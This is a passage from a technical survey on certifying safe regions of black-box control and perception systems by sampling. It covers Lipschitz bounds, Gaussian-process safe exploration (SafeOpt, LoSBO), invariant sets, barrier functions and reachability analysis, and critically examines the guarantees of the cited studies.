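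This is enough to rule out the unsafe band, 0.01 nautical miles deep, that random samples could miss. Suppose runs on both edges of the band show an error of 4 pixels. For the error to pass 10 pixels in between, it would have to climb 6 pixels within 0.005 nautical miles of one edge, a slope of at least 1,200 pixels per nautical mile. If the tester can justify a maximum slope below that, the band cannot exist between those runs.

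The balls together are also the most that this assumption can certify. Given exact outputs $y_i$ at the sampled inputs $x_i$, consider a system whose error is

$$\min_i \big(y_i + L\,\|x - x_i\|\big).$$

It agrees with every run, is never steeper than $L$, and has an error above 10 everywhere outside the balls. Certifying a larger region therefore requires more runs, a smaller $L$, or a stronger assumption.

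The output also has to change gradually. A pass/fail result jumps between two values at the boundary, so no finite $L$ bounds its rate of change. The error in pixels has the same problem wherever the network stops marking any runway.

The main drawback is the number of runs. If a unit square is divided into cells 0.2 wide, 25 runs, one at the center of each cell, can certify the whole square. A ten-dimensional unit cube has $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ such cells, which would take more than 18 years at a minute per run. Each run also needs more margin in higher dimensions, because its ball has to reach the corners of its cell. The corners are 0.14 from the center in two dimensions and 0.32 in ten, so with $L = 30$ the required margin rises from 4.2 to 9.5 pixels. Doubling $L$ halves the radius of every ball, so the cells have to be half as wide, which takes 4 times as many runs in two dimensions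 and 1,024 times as many in ten. By contrast, the 1,379 random runs that certify 99.5 percent of a box are enough in any number of dimensions.

The margin falls to zero as inputs approach the boundary, and the certified balls shrink with it, so some strip along the boundary stays uncertified no matter how many runs the tester makes.

### Where the limit comes from

Runs alone cannot determine $L$, because the steepest slope between any two of them is only a lower bound and there could be a steeper rise between samples. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving $L$ from physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulations. Physical knowledge works best for things with inertia, such as vehicles, but no comparable law limits how quickly a neural network's output changes from one image to the next.

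Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, estimate a limit of this kind from simulations. Their tool, DryVR, checks driving systems in which the rules for switching between maneuvers are open to inspection, but the vehicle's motion comes from a black-box simulator. It relies on a limit on how far apart two runs can drift when they start close together. If $\tau_1(t)$ and $\tau_2(t)$ are the states of two runs at time $t$, the limit has the form

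$$|\tau_1(t) - \tau_2(t)| \le |\tau_1(0) - \tau_2(0)|\,K e^{\gamma t},$$

so that $Ke^{\gamma t}$ acts as a Lipschitz constant that changes over time. Taking logarithms turns the search for $K$ and $\gamma$ into fitting a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{|\tau_1(t) - \tau_2(t)|}{|\tau_1(0) - \tau_2(0)|} \le \gamma t + \ln K.$$

DryVR simulates runs from random starting states, computes the left-hand side for pairs of runs at many moments, and looks for the lowest line that lies above all the points. It then simulates a few runs and widens each by the fitted limit into a tube meant to contain every run that starts nearby. If no tube touches an unsafe state, the whole starting set is safe. If the result is unclear, DryVR splits the starting set and tries again. For a car overtaking another that starts about 15 units of distance ahead, DryVR confirmed safety after four refinements, in 208 seconds.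 When the other car started only about 5 units ahead, DryVR found an unsafe run.

Fan and colleagues prove that these verdicts are correct if the fitted limit is correct, but they have only a statistical guarantee for the limit itself. They claim that $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ random points are enough to ensure, with confidence $1-\delta$, that the line fails on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all points. That number looks too low, because the proof treats the line as fixed before sampling, although its two unknowns are fitted to the sample. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, their formula gives 691 points, while the sharper scenario bound for two unknowns gives about 920. Both counts also assume that the points are independent, and points from the same run are not.

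Fan and colleagues checked the fitted limits on 1,000 new runs per maneuver, comparing every pair of runs at every moment. With more than 10 training runs, the limit held at 96 percent of these points, and with more than 20, it held at over 99.9 percent. The conclusion that every starting state is safe therefore depends on a limit known to hold almost everywhere, and the exceptions could affect that conclusion.

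### Gaussian processes

A Lipschitz constant describes the steepest change anywhere in the domain, so it can greatly overestimate how fast the function changes elsewhere. A Gaussian process is a surrogate that gives a prediction and a measure of uncertainty at every input. For simplicity, we now work with the safety margin $g(x) = 10 - f(x)$, which is zero or more exactly when the run is safe.

Before any runs, the model treats the unknown margin at each input as a random quantity with a bell-curve distribution, usually centered on zero. The margins at different inputs are correlated, and a function called the kernel specifies by how much. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

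$$k(x, x') = v^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2w^2}\right).$$

Here $v$ is the typical size of the margin, and the length scale $w$ is how far apart two inputs must be for their margins to be only weakly correlated. Other kernels, such as those in the Matérn family, allow rougher functions.

Suppose $v$ is 4 pixels and one exact run gives a margin of 6 pixels. At an input whose correlation with the sampled one is $\rho$, the model predicts a margin of $6\rho$ with a standard deviation of $4\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Half a length scale away, the predicted margin is 5.3 pixels with a standard deviation of 1.9. One length scale away, it is 3.6 with a standard deviation of 3.2. At three length scales, the prediction and standard deviation have almost returned to their values before the run, zero and 4.

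For $t$ runs with noisy results $y$, the prediction and its variance are

$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} k_t(x).$$

The vector $k_t(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each sampled input, the matrix $K_t$ lists those between the sampled inputs, and $\lambda$ is the assumed noise variance. The results $y$ appear only in the first formula. The stated uncertainty depends on the kernel and on which inputs were sampled, so even a very surprising result doesn't change it unless the tester also revises the kernel's settings.

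### Safe, unsafe and undecided

*Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (2013) uses such a model to sort inputs by whether an unknown function lies above or below a threshold. Its algorithm, LSE, works with a lower and an upper confidence bound,

$$\underline{g}_t(x) = \mu_t(x) - \beta\sigma_t(x), \qquad \overline{g}_t(x) = \mu_t(x) + \beta\sigma_t(x),$$

where the factor $\beta$ sets how cautious the bounds are. Leaving aside a small tolerance that lets the algorithm finish, each input gets one of three labels:

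- safe, if $\underline{g}_t(x) \ge 0$;
- unsafe, if $\overline{g}_t(x) < 0$;
- undecided, if zero lies between the two bounds.

In the example with one run and $\beta = 2$, inputs within two-thirds of a length scale of the run count as safe, and the rest are undecided.

The next run goes to the undecided input where the threshold lies deepest inside the interval, meaning the one with the largest value of

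$$\min\big(\overline{g}_t(x),\, -\underline{g}_t(x)\big).$$

An input with bounds of −1 and 9 pixels scores 1, because it is probably safe. One with bounds of −4 and 4 scores 4, so it is tested first. This rule concentrates runs near the boundary and in unexplored areas rather than on inputs with a clear outcome. When no undecided inputs remain, or the budget runs out, the inputs labeled safe form the learned region, which is an under-approximation as long as the bounds hold.

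Other rules for choosing runs suit other aims. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) choose the run expected to add the most volume to the region identified as above the threshold, which suits a user who wants the largest possible safe region. *Truncated Variance Reduction*, by Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, uses one rule both to find a function's maximum and to map where it exceeds a threshold. Bayesian safety validation, which Moss and colleagues applied to the runway detector, also relies on a Gaussian process.

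### Sampling only where safety is already inferred

Level set estimation can call for a run at any undecided input, and some of those runs will fail. That is harmless in a simulator, but on a real aircraft it could mean a crash. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm called SafeOpt that makes a run only where it has already inferred safety. It needs a starting set $S_0$ of inputs that the user knows to be safe, and then repeats these steps:

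1. Update the Gaussian process and compute the bounds $\underline{g}_t$ and $\overline{g}_t$.
2. Enlarge the safe set with the Lipschitz certificate, using the lower bound in place of a measured margin:
$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{x' \in X : \underline{g}_t(x) - L\,\|x - x'\| \ge 0\}.$$
3. Within $S_t$, find the inputs that could still turn out to be the best, and those where a good result could certify new inputs.
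4. Run the system at whichever of these has the widest gap between its bounds.

The algorithm's main purpose is to find the best safe input, such as the best controller settings, and the map of safe inputs is a by-product. Sui and colleagues tested it on movie recommendations and on therapeutic electrical stimulation of the spinal cord.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that, if the bounds are valid, a search of this kind eventually covers everything it can safely reach from the starting set, up to a small tolerance. But the search cannot cross an unsafe gap. If the detector worked below 3 degrees and above 5 but not in between, a search starting at 2 degrees would never find the safe region above 5. Coverage could then be low with no sign of it in the results.

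*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) reports the first test of SafeOpt on a real robot, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The inputs were two gains, which set how strongly the drone reacts to its position error and to its speed. In each experiment the drone had to move 1 meter sideways within 5 seconds. The researchers scored the flight by its tracking error and control effort, and counted it as safe if the score was above a threshold. They used the score as a stand-in for stability because an unstable drone scores much worse.

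The algorithm could choose among 10,000 combinations of gains, some of which would certainly have crashed the drone. It started from one stable but sluggish setting. In 30 experiments, no flight fell below the threshold, and the final controller was fast and smooth. An ordinary optimizer with the same model would have begun at the most uncertain corner of the grid, where the controller is unstable.

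This was a physical test, but it gives little evidence about the learned region as a whole. Berkenkamp and colleagues did not report flying a random sample of the settings labeled safe, which would have measured purity. Even if 30 randomly chosen settings all proved safe, that would show only that at least 79 percent of the region is safe, at 99.9 percent confidence. The system was also simpler than those with neural components, since the part being tuned was a linear formula with two numbers. The researchers also made two changes that matter for the theory. First, they dropped the Lipschitz constant, which they saw as one more setting to tune, and labeled inputs safe using the Gaussian process alone. Second, they set $\beta$ to 2.

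### A norm nobody knows

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that choices like $\beta = 2$ invalidate SafeOpt's safety guarantee. For the bounds to hold at all inputs and all steps with confidence $1-\delta$, a valid choice is

$$\beta_t = \|g\|_k + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\!\left(I + \frac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right)\right)}.$$

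The second term can be computed from the sampled inputs and a limit $R$ on the noise. The first, $\|g\|_k$, is the norm of the unknown function in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that can be built from the kernel. If $g$ is a weighted sum of kernels centered on points $x_i$, with weights $\alpha_i$, then

$$\|g\|_k^2 = \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(x_i, x_j).$$

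*Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization* (2026) describes the norm as a measure of complexity: the smaller it is, the smoother the function or the better it fits the kernel. A narrow spike between samples would make it large. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, use a result that makes the link to Lipschitz constants explicit:

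$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le \|g\|_k \sqrt{k(x,x) + k(x',x') - 2k(x,x')}.$$

The norm is therefore a Lipschitz constant, with distance measured by the kernel. Like $L$, it has to come from outside the data.

To see what happens without a valid norm, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of exactly 10. A valid $\beta$ for these functions is above 10, five times the usual choice. They first drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy samples for each function and computed the bounds with $\beta = 2$. On average, the function left its bounds somewhere in 27 percent of the data sets. They then ran SafeOpt and their own alternative, LoSBO, 10,000 times on each function, for 20 steps at a time:

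| Setting | Never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta = 2$ | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% |
| SafeOpt, true norm 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |

Violations were fairly rare for most functions, which may explain why so many trials with $\beta = 2$ have gone well. But a user cannot tell beforehand whether their function is one with frequent violations, and cannot tune $\beta$ by trial and error when a violation would break the machine. Violations also occurred when the assumed length scale was four times too long.

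Assuming a very large norm as a precaution doesn't solve the problem, because even assuming twice the true norm stopped two-thirds of the runs from exploring at all. Fiedler and colleagues also reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. The formulas that use samples generally give lower bounds and require exact function values.

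Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), uses the Gaussian process only to decide which run would be most useful. Safety comes from the measured margin $y$ of each run, a limit $E$ on the noise and the Lipschitz constant:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} \cup \{x \in X : y_{t-1} - E - L\,\|x - x_{t-1}\| \ge 0\}.$$

This is the certificate from the start of the section, so the safe set is the starting set plus a union of balls. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, every run is safe with certainty, whatever the kernel or $\beta$. But SafeOpt's proof that the search covers everything reachable no longer applies. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO could fail to explore properly in unusual cases, although they saw no such failure in their experiments.

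The zeros for LoSBO in the table follow from the proof, because the researchers computed $L$ from the true function and added 10 percent. A real user wouldn't know that function. The researchers tested a wrong norm but not a wrong $L$, so the experiments don't establish that LoSBO is safer when both are guesses. The argument for LoSBO is that an engineer can interpret a slope and sometimes justify a limit on it.

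SafeOpt and LoSBO also search a grid of inputs, which becomes impractical above about three dimensions. Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant that searches inside the balls directly, without a grid. This takes much less computation, but each run still certifies only one ball.

### Estimating the norm

Practice has changed little since this criticism. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) report in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that most applications of safe optimization still set $\beta$ to a constant such as 2 or 3. They grant that this may still produce usefully cautious behavior, though without a guarantee. Their review lists uses of SafeOpt and its variants on quadrotors, rotary drives, an inverted pendulum and walking robots, as well as one study that reported safety violations caused by wrong Gaussian process settings. Researchers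 have also used the Lipschitz-only approach to tune a car's steering controller, but Stenger and colleagues add that finding an upper limit on $L$ is "not trivial" in practice either.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses the scenario approach to handle noise, but still assumes the norm is known. Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate it during the search. At each step, their method generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the runs so far, up to noise, and computes the norm of each. It then takes roughly the 80th largest norm as its limit, unless an earlier estimate was higher. A version of the scenario bound that allows for discarded samples shows, with 99 percent confidence, that this limit is high enough with a probability of at least 90 percent. The theorem combines this result with the confidence bounds and gives a probability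 of about 89 percent that all runs are safe, which is low for a safety-critical machine.

They also estimate separate norms for small cubes around the sampled inputs. A function is often roughest where the system is unsafe. For example, when a tiny change in settings takes a controller past its stability limit, it diverges instead of settling down, and the outcome changes hugely. A single norm for the whole domain has to allow for that jump everywhere, but a local norm inside the safe region does not.

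The estimate fell below the true norm for two of 200 artificial test functions. Tokmak and colleagues then tested the algorithm on neural-network controllers for six simulated tasks, including a lunar lander and a four-legged robot. They trained each controller in simulation, changed the conditions (for instance, by adding wind), and let the algorithm tune a constant correction of one to eight numbers to the controller's output. The algorithm improved the score in all six tasks without violating the limit. SafeOpt with too small a norm often violated it, sometimes crashing the lander. On a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to keep upright, the method tuned two parameters of a conventional controller in 30 safe runs.

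These results are encouraging, but the guarantee assumes that the norm of the true function is drawn from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions, which is hard to check. A system with a narrow unsafe spike may be nothing like the functions that the researchers' generator produces. The researchers acknowledge that their assumption imposes a prior on the unknown function, but they argue that fixing an upper limit in advance does too, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm.

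*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) addresses an easier case, in which every run is safe and noise-free. This excludes most physical trials but suits testing in a deterministic simulator. The norm of the smoothest function through the samples never exceeds the true norm, and it rises as samples accumulate. The method estimates the true norm, or an upper bound on it, from how quickly the approximation error shrinks. The estimate still depends on that trend continuing. If the function had a spike narrow enough to fall between samples, the data and the estimate would be the same as without it.

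## Safe regions for systems that act over time

A controller acts many times per second, and each output changes the next input. A state can therefore meet the specification now and still lead to a failure that the controller can't prevent. Suppose a car is 30 meters from a wall and driving toward it at 20 meters per second, with brakes that can slow it by at most 5 meters per second every second. Stopping from speed $v$ takes at least $v^2/10$ meters, which is 40 meters here, so the car will hit the wall whatever the controller does.

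### Invariant and reachable sets

The car's state $x$ consists of its distance $d$ from the wall and its speed $v$. Let $f(x,u)$ be the next state if the controller applies the control $u$, such as a certain braking force. Control theory describes safety over time with three kinds of set:

- The **backward reachable set** contains every state from which failure is inevitable, whatever the controller does. For the car, these are the states with $d < v^2/10$.
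- A **controlled invariant set** is a set in which every state has some control $u$ that keeps $f(x,u)$ inside the set. The states with $d \ge v^2/10$ form such a set, because full braking keeps the car in it.
- An **invariant set** is one that the system does not leave with the controller it actually has. If the controller never brakes at more than half force, the car needs $v^2/5$ meters to stop, and the states with $d \ge v^2/5$ form an invariant set.

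A car with the half-force controller will crash if it is traveling at 20 meters per second and is 60 meters from the wall, although a better controller could still stop it. Someone testing a finished system needs the invariant set, while an engineer designing an emergency controller needs the controlled invariant set.

Both kinds of invariance concern only the next step, but they guarantee safety forever. If every state in the set leads to a state in the set, the same condition applies again at every later step. This argument requires the condition to hold for every state in the set, but sampling can usually show only that it holds for most states.

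### Finding an almost invariant set

Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, search for the largest invariant set that contains no failures, which they call the system's safe operable domain. The tester chooses the starting state of the system under test and of everything around it, such as other vehicles. A testing policy then controls those other participants while the run unfolds. The search works as follows:

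1. Cover all states that are not failures with small boxes of half-width $\delta$.
2. Start a run at the center of a randomly chosen box and follow it for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the run ends in a failure, remove the starting box and any boxes that earlier runs have linked to it.
4. If the run reaches a harmless state outside the covered set, add a box there, unless the search has already removed that state.
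5. When enough runs in a row have changed nothing, shrink the boxes, demand a smaller error and a higher confidence, and repeat.

The result is an almost invariant set, meaning that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the box centers lead out of it at the next step. The number of runs needed is again given by Wilks's formula, $\ln\beta/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 2,302 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 90 percent confidence. The stated confidence is somewhat too high, because every change to the set begins a new attempt and the formula doesn't correct for repeated attempts.

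Weng and colleagues reduce the number of runs needed by assuming a limit on how far the state can move in one step. Only states within that distance of the set's edge can leave the set at the next step, so the search needs to test only a strip along the edge.

They prove that, as the number of runs grows without limit, the probability of finding the largest invariant set tends to one. They also prove that different testing policies lead to the same set in the limit if the policies can produce the same dangerous actions, so an aggressive policy may find the set with fewer runs. Neither theorem gives a rate of convergence, so a tester who stops after 5,000 runs cannot use them to calculate how far the result is from the true set.

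The test system was a pair of simulated mobile robots with a conventional collision-avoidance controller and no neural network. Six numbers described the state: the distance between the robots in two directions and each robot's velocity in two directions. The controller came with a theoretical safe set, which the researchers could compare with the one they found by sampling. When the robots were heading toward each other, the sampled set was smaller. The theoretical set is for a controller that reacts continuously, but this one updated every 0.1 seconds, so the robots needed more distance between them.

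With the more aggressive policy, the search took 5,250 runs on average. About 1.08 percent of the non-failing states lay outside the resulting set, close to the 1.09 percent collision rate estimated from 50,000 random runs. This agreement supports the size of the set but not its shape. The method also needs much more computation as the number of state variables grows. At the final resolution, covering the whole space takes about 250,000 boxes, and another velocity variable would multiply that by five.

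### Barrier functions from a linear program

Wu and colleagues avoid boxes by describing the region with a formula. A barrier function $h$ is negative at every state that violates the specification and satisfies

$$h(f(x)) \ge \gamma\, h(x)$$

at every allowed state, for some fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If $h(x)$ is zero or more, then so is $h(f(x))$, so the states with $h(x) \ge 0$ form an invariant set. For the braking car, a natural candidate is the distance left over after stopping, $d - v^2/10$. Full braking keeps this quantity constant, so it never falls below zero if it starts at zero or more.

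The inputs are $N$ states drawn uniformly from the allowed set $X$, together with the next state $y_i$ that follows each $x_i$. Inside $X$, $h$ is a polynomial with $m$ unknown coefficients $a$. Outside $X$, it is fixed at $-1$. The method solves

$$\min_{a,\,\lambda \ge 0} \lambda \quad\text{such that}\quad h(a,y_i) \ge \gamma\, h(a,x_i) - \lambda \;\text{ for } i = 1,\dots,N,$$

with the further condition that $h$ is slightly positive at one chosen state, so that the region isn't empty. If the smallest $\lambda$ is zero, the barrier condition holds at all the samples. A second linear program then keeps $\lambda$ at zero and makes the sum of $h$ over 1,000 evenly spaced states as large as possible, as a stand-in for the volume of the region. If $\lambda$ stays above zero, the method gives no guarantee.

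The learned region $L$ consists of the allowed states with $h \ge 0$. By the scenario approach, with confidence $1-\beta$,

$$\Pr[f(x) \in L \mid x \in L] \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{P(L)} \quad\text{if}\quad N \ge \frac{2}{\alpha}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + m + 1\right).$$

Here $P(L)$ is the share of allowed states that lie in $L$. Dividing by it converts a share of the domain into a share of the region, as it did for purity.

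For a Van der Pol oscillator with two state variables, Wu and colleagues estimated the largest invariant set separately by simulating a million starting states for 500 steps. It filled 59.1 percent of the allowed states. With a polynomial of degree 12 and a confidence of $1-10^{-20}$, their method gave these regions:

| $\alpha$ | Samples | Region, share of allowed states | Guaranteed to stay at the next step |
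|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 921 | 66.5% | 54.9% |
| 0.1 | 2,762 | 62.3% | 84.0% |
| 0.05 | 5,523 | 56.3% | 91.1% |
| 0.01 | 27,611 | 53.5% | 98.1% |

The regions for $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ are larger than the largest invariant set, so at least 11 and 5 percent of their states, respectively, lead to a violation within 500 steps. The region for $\alpha = 0.01$ lies inside the invariant set and covers 91 percent of it. The method also handled a system with six state variables in 19 seconds, while two methods that were given the equations found no solution within an hour.

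Controlled invariant sets are harder to compute because the barrier condition has to hold for the best available control, and taking the maximum over controls makes the problem nonlinear. Wu and colleagues replace the maximum with a weighted average over a grid of controls. If the average is high enough, so is the maximum. They start with equal weights, solve the linear program, shift most of the weight to whichever control looks best, and solve again. They then fix the weights and solve the final program with new samples. In an example with two state variables, the region grew from 8 percent of the allowed states to as much as 69 percent. For a weather-like model with 12 variables, the region covered 79 percent of the allowed states, and at least 98.7 percent of the states in the region had a control that kept the system inside at the next step.

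All of these test systems were short sets of equations, and none contained a neural controller.

### Adding unknown disturbances

*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* extends the approach to systems with random disturbances from an unknown distribution. Error can now come from both the system's state and the disturbance. The paper's basic certificate accepts or rejects the whole allowed set $X$ instead of finding a region inside it. If it accepts $X$, then with confidence $1-\delta$, at least a fraction $1-\alpha_1$ of the states in $X$ stay in $X$ at the next step with probability at least $1-\alpha_2$.

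The proof first uses the scenario approach to limit the combined chance of a violation, over random states and disturbances, to $\alpha_1\alpha_2$. If more than a fraction $\alpha_1$ of the states had a violation chance above $\alpha_2$, the combined chance would exceed this limit. The required number of samples is therefore

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\alpha_1\alpha_2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m + 1\right).$$

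For two state variables, $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 0.05$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, this comes to 15,053 samples.

Another version uses fewer states, 3,764, but tries 45 disturbances at each. It gives the same guarantee on paper, although the proof is looser than necessary. It shows that for 95 percent of the states, 45 fresh disturbances would all keep the system inside with a probability of at least 80 percent. Since $0.995^{45}$ is about 0.8, the chance of leaving at one step from those states is at most about 0.5 percent, not 5 percent. The same bound with one disturbance per state would take about 150,000 samples, roughly as many as the 169,380 runs here, so this version reduces the number of starting states but not the total number of runs.

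The paper's third certificate gives each state its own limit on the chance of leaving $X$. It uses a function $h$ that is never negative, equals 1 outside $X$, and rises by at most $\lambda$ on average at each step. The chance of leaving from $x$ is then at most $h(x) + \lambda$. The test used a predator-prey model in which disturbances sometimes push the state out of $X$. The simpler certificates failed, as they should have. Near the edge, the third certificate guaranteed a 30 percent chance of staying, compared with 44 percent in simulation. Near the center, the figures were 97 percent and almost exactly 100 percent.

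Another test used a car in the driving simulator CARLA that had to keep its speed between 20 and 60 kilometers per hour. The basic certificate accepted the car with $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 0.05$. The car used a conventional PID controller, which adjusts the throttle and brakes according to the speed error, so this test had no neural controller either.

### How one-step errors build up

If a system has a 0.1 percent chance of leaving its region at each step, independently of earlier steps, the chance that it leaves within 1,000 steps is

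$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

At ten steps per second, this takes less than two minutes. The guarantee for the car in CARLA is much weaker. Even if the car visited only the 95 percent of states that satisfy the limit, a 5 percent chance of leaving at each step would give it a 0.6 percent chance of staying inside for 100 steps.

Real steps are not independent, so the outcome can be much better or much worse than this calculation. In the oscillator example, a guarantee of 98.1 percent per step would leave almost no runs inside after 500 independent steps, yet the region found with $\alpha = 0.01$ kept all of them. The outcome is worse if the system keeps returning to the exceptions. Exceptions making up 5 percent of the speeds between 20 and 60 kilometers per hour could fill a band 2 kilometers per hour wide around 40, the speed the controller tries to maintain, and the certificate would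 still hold. A uniform sample rarely lands in that band, but the car would spend most of its time there. A real car cannot drop from 40 to below 20 in a fraction of a second, but the certificate doesn't use that fact.

Wu and colleagues write that the one-step guarantee "can be applied recursively" whenever the system is in the region. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* defends the same claim by arguing that whether a state is safe depends on where it lies, not on how often the system visits it. It concedes that this does not make every trajectory safe, but still calls the result a rigorous step-by-step assurance. The argument is correct for any single known state. But the certificate gives only the share of states that are safe, without identifying them, so the chance that the current state is safe depends on where the system tends to go.

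Weng and colleagues similarly describe a domain in which the system stays safe "indefinitely with high probability", but their definition limits only exits at the next step.

A valid limit over many steps has to account for the states that the system visits. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the region from which a deterministic system leaves at the next step. Let $M$ again be the largest density ratio, here between the states visited at any one step and a uniform sample of the region. Adding up the chances for $T$ steps gives

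$$\Pr[\text{leaves within } T \text{ steps}] \le T M \varepsilon,$$

whether or not the steps are independent. To keep the total below 1 percent over 1,000 steps with $M = 10$, the tester needs $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. With the oscillator's polynomial and confidence level, that takes at least 276 million samples. For a controller that settles at a target, $M$ has no upper limit, because the visited states crowd into an ever smaller area.

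The most complete remedy is to certify the barrier condition throughout the region, without exceptions, so that the system never leaves it. This is possible with enough samples and Lipschitz constants for $f$ and $h$. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* notes that existing methods for longer horizons typically rely on such constants. An operator can also recheck the state as the system runs, as predictive monitors do.

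Sampling whole runs requires no such constants. If 1,379 runs of 1,000 steps each, from random starting states, are all safe, the tester has 99.9 percent confidence that at least 99.5 percent of starting states are safe for all 1,000 steps. Each run counts as one sample, so it doesn't matter how its steps depend on each other or where the system goes. The test takes about 1.4 million steps and supports no conclusion about what happens after step 1,000.

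### Reachability with whole-run checks

Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, use whole runs to check a region that they compute in another way. They start from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a standard method for finding backward reachable sets when the equations of motion are known. Let $l(x)$ be the distance from failure, such as the gap between a car and an obstacle. The value $V(x,t)$ is the smallest gap that occurs between time $t$ and a fixed end time $T$ if the controller does as well as possible. States with $V(x,0) \le 0$ form the backward reachable set for that period. The value function solves

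$$\min\left\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + H,\; l - V\right\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x),$$

where $H$, called the Hamiltonian, is the fastest rate at which any control can increase the value:

$$H = \max_u\, \nabla V \cdot f(x,u).$$

In this formula, $f$ is the rate at which the state changes, which can't be read directly from a black box. Chilakamarri and colleagues therefore estimate it by running the simulator for a very short time $\Delta$ and dividing the change in state by $\Delta$. They do this for many random controls and keep the largest result. A neural network learns to predict $H$ from the state and the gradient $\nabla V$, and existing software then solves the equation. Because the gradients in the solution differ from the random ones used in training, Chilakamarri and colleagues sample again around the computed gradients and repeat the process.

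They also tried a shortcut that tests only the extreme controls, such as full braking with full steering. The shortcut is exact when the control enters the equations linearly, because the best control is then always an extreme one. Otherwise it underestimates $H$ and makes the computed unsafe set too large.

The networks can be wrong, so none of these steps guarantees that the region is safe. Chilakamarri and colleagues therefore simulate whole runs under the learned safety controller and use conformal prediction to choose a margin. With confidence $1-10^{-10}$, at most a chosen fraction of the states whose value exceeds this margin lead to a failure before time $T$. This guarantee of purity covers the whole period rather than one step.

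They tested the method in simulation on two systems. The first was a car with six state variables that slides when braking and steering together exceed the grip of its tires. It had to avoid a round obstacle for 1.5 seconds. The second was a four-legged robot avoiding an obstacle half a meter in radius. The table shows how much of the state space each method could not certify at two levels of purity, so lower numbers mean a larger safe region:

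| Method | Car, 99% | Car, 99.9% | Robot, 99% | Robot, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned Hamiltonian | 3.5% | 4.3% | 6.9% | 8.4% |
| Extreme controls only | 3.9% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 34.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.0% | 7.4% | 14.5% | 34.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with discounting | 3.8% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 30.8% |
| Learned model of the dynamics | 5.6% | 5.6% | 11.0% | 17.5% |

All five methods went through the same whole-run check, so these differences reflect how much each method had to give up to pass it. The learned Hamiltonian did best in every column, and its advantage was largest for the robot. The researchers then used its region to override a simple controller when the robot came too close to obstacles. The robot went through a gap between the obstacles, but had to detour when the region came from the learned dynamics model.

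The robot is also the only test system in these studies with a neural controller inside the black box, a network trained by reinforcement learning to convert speed and turning commands into joint angles. The learned safety controllers that Chilakamarri and colleagues added to both systems were also neural networks. No test system relied on learned perception, such as a camera network, so the results don't show how errors like the runway detector's would affect a safe region over time.

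The method also needs a fast simulator. For the car, the researchers tried 10,000 controls at each of a million data points, which took 10 billion short simulations. The robot's simulator was slower, so they tried only six controls per point.

The end time also affects which states count as safe. The car from the start of this section, 30 meters from a wall at 20 meters per second, would travel only 24 meters in 1.5 seconds of full braking. An analysis over 1.5 seconds would count its state as safe, although the car hits the wall after 2 seconds. The end time would have to be at least 2 seconds to include this crash, and 4 seconds to cover every stop from that speed.

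## Experiments where the true safe region can be checked

Researchers can check a learned region against the true safe set when the system is just a small neural network whose input is a few numbers instead of camera images. A computer can run the smallest of these networks more than a million times per second, so sampling takes almost no time.

### Why exact answers stop at small networks

AllDNN-Verification is Marzari and colleagues' name for the problem of finding every input in a domain at which a deep neural network (DNN) meets its specification. One exact solution uses a verifier, a program that reads the network's weights and can prove that a specification holds throughout a box of inputs. The method records each box that the verifier proves entirely safe or entirely unsafe. It cuts mixed boxes in half and checks each half, down to a fixed resolution.

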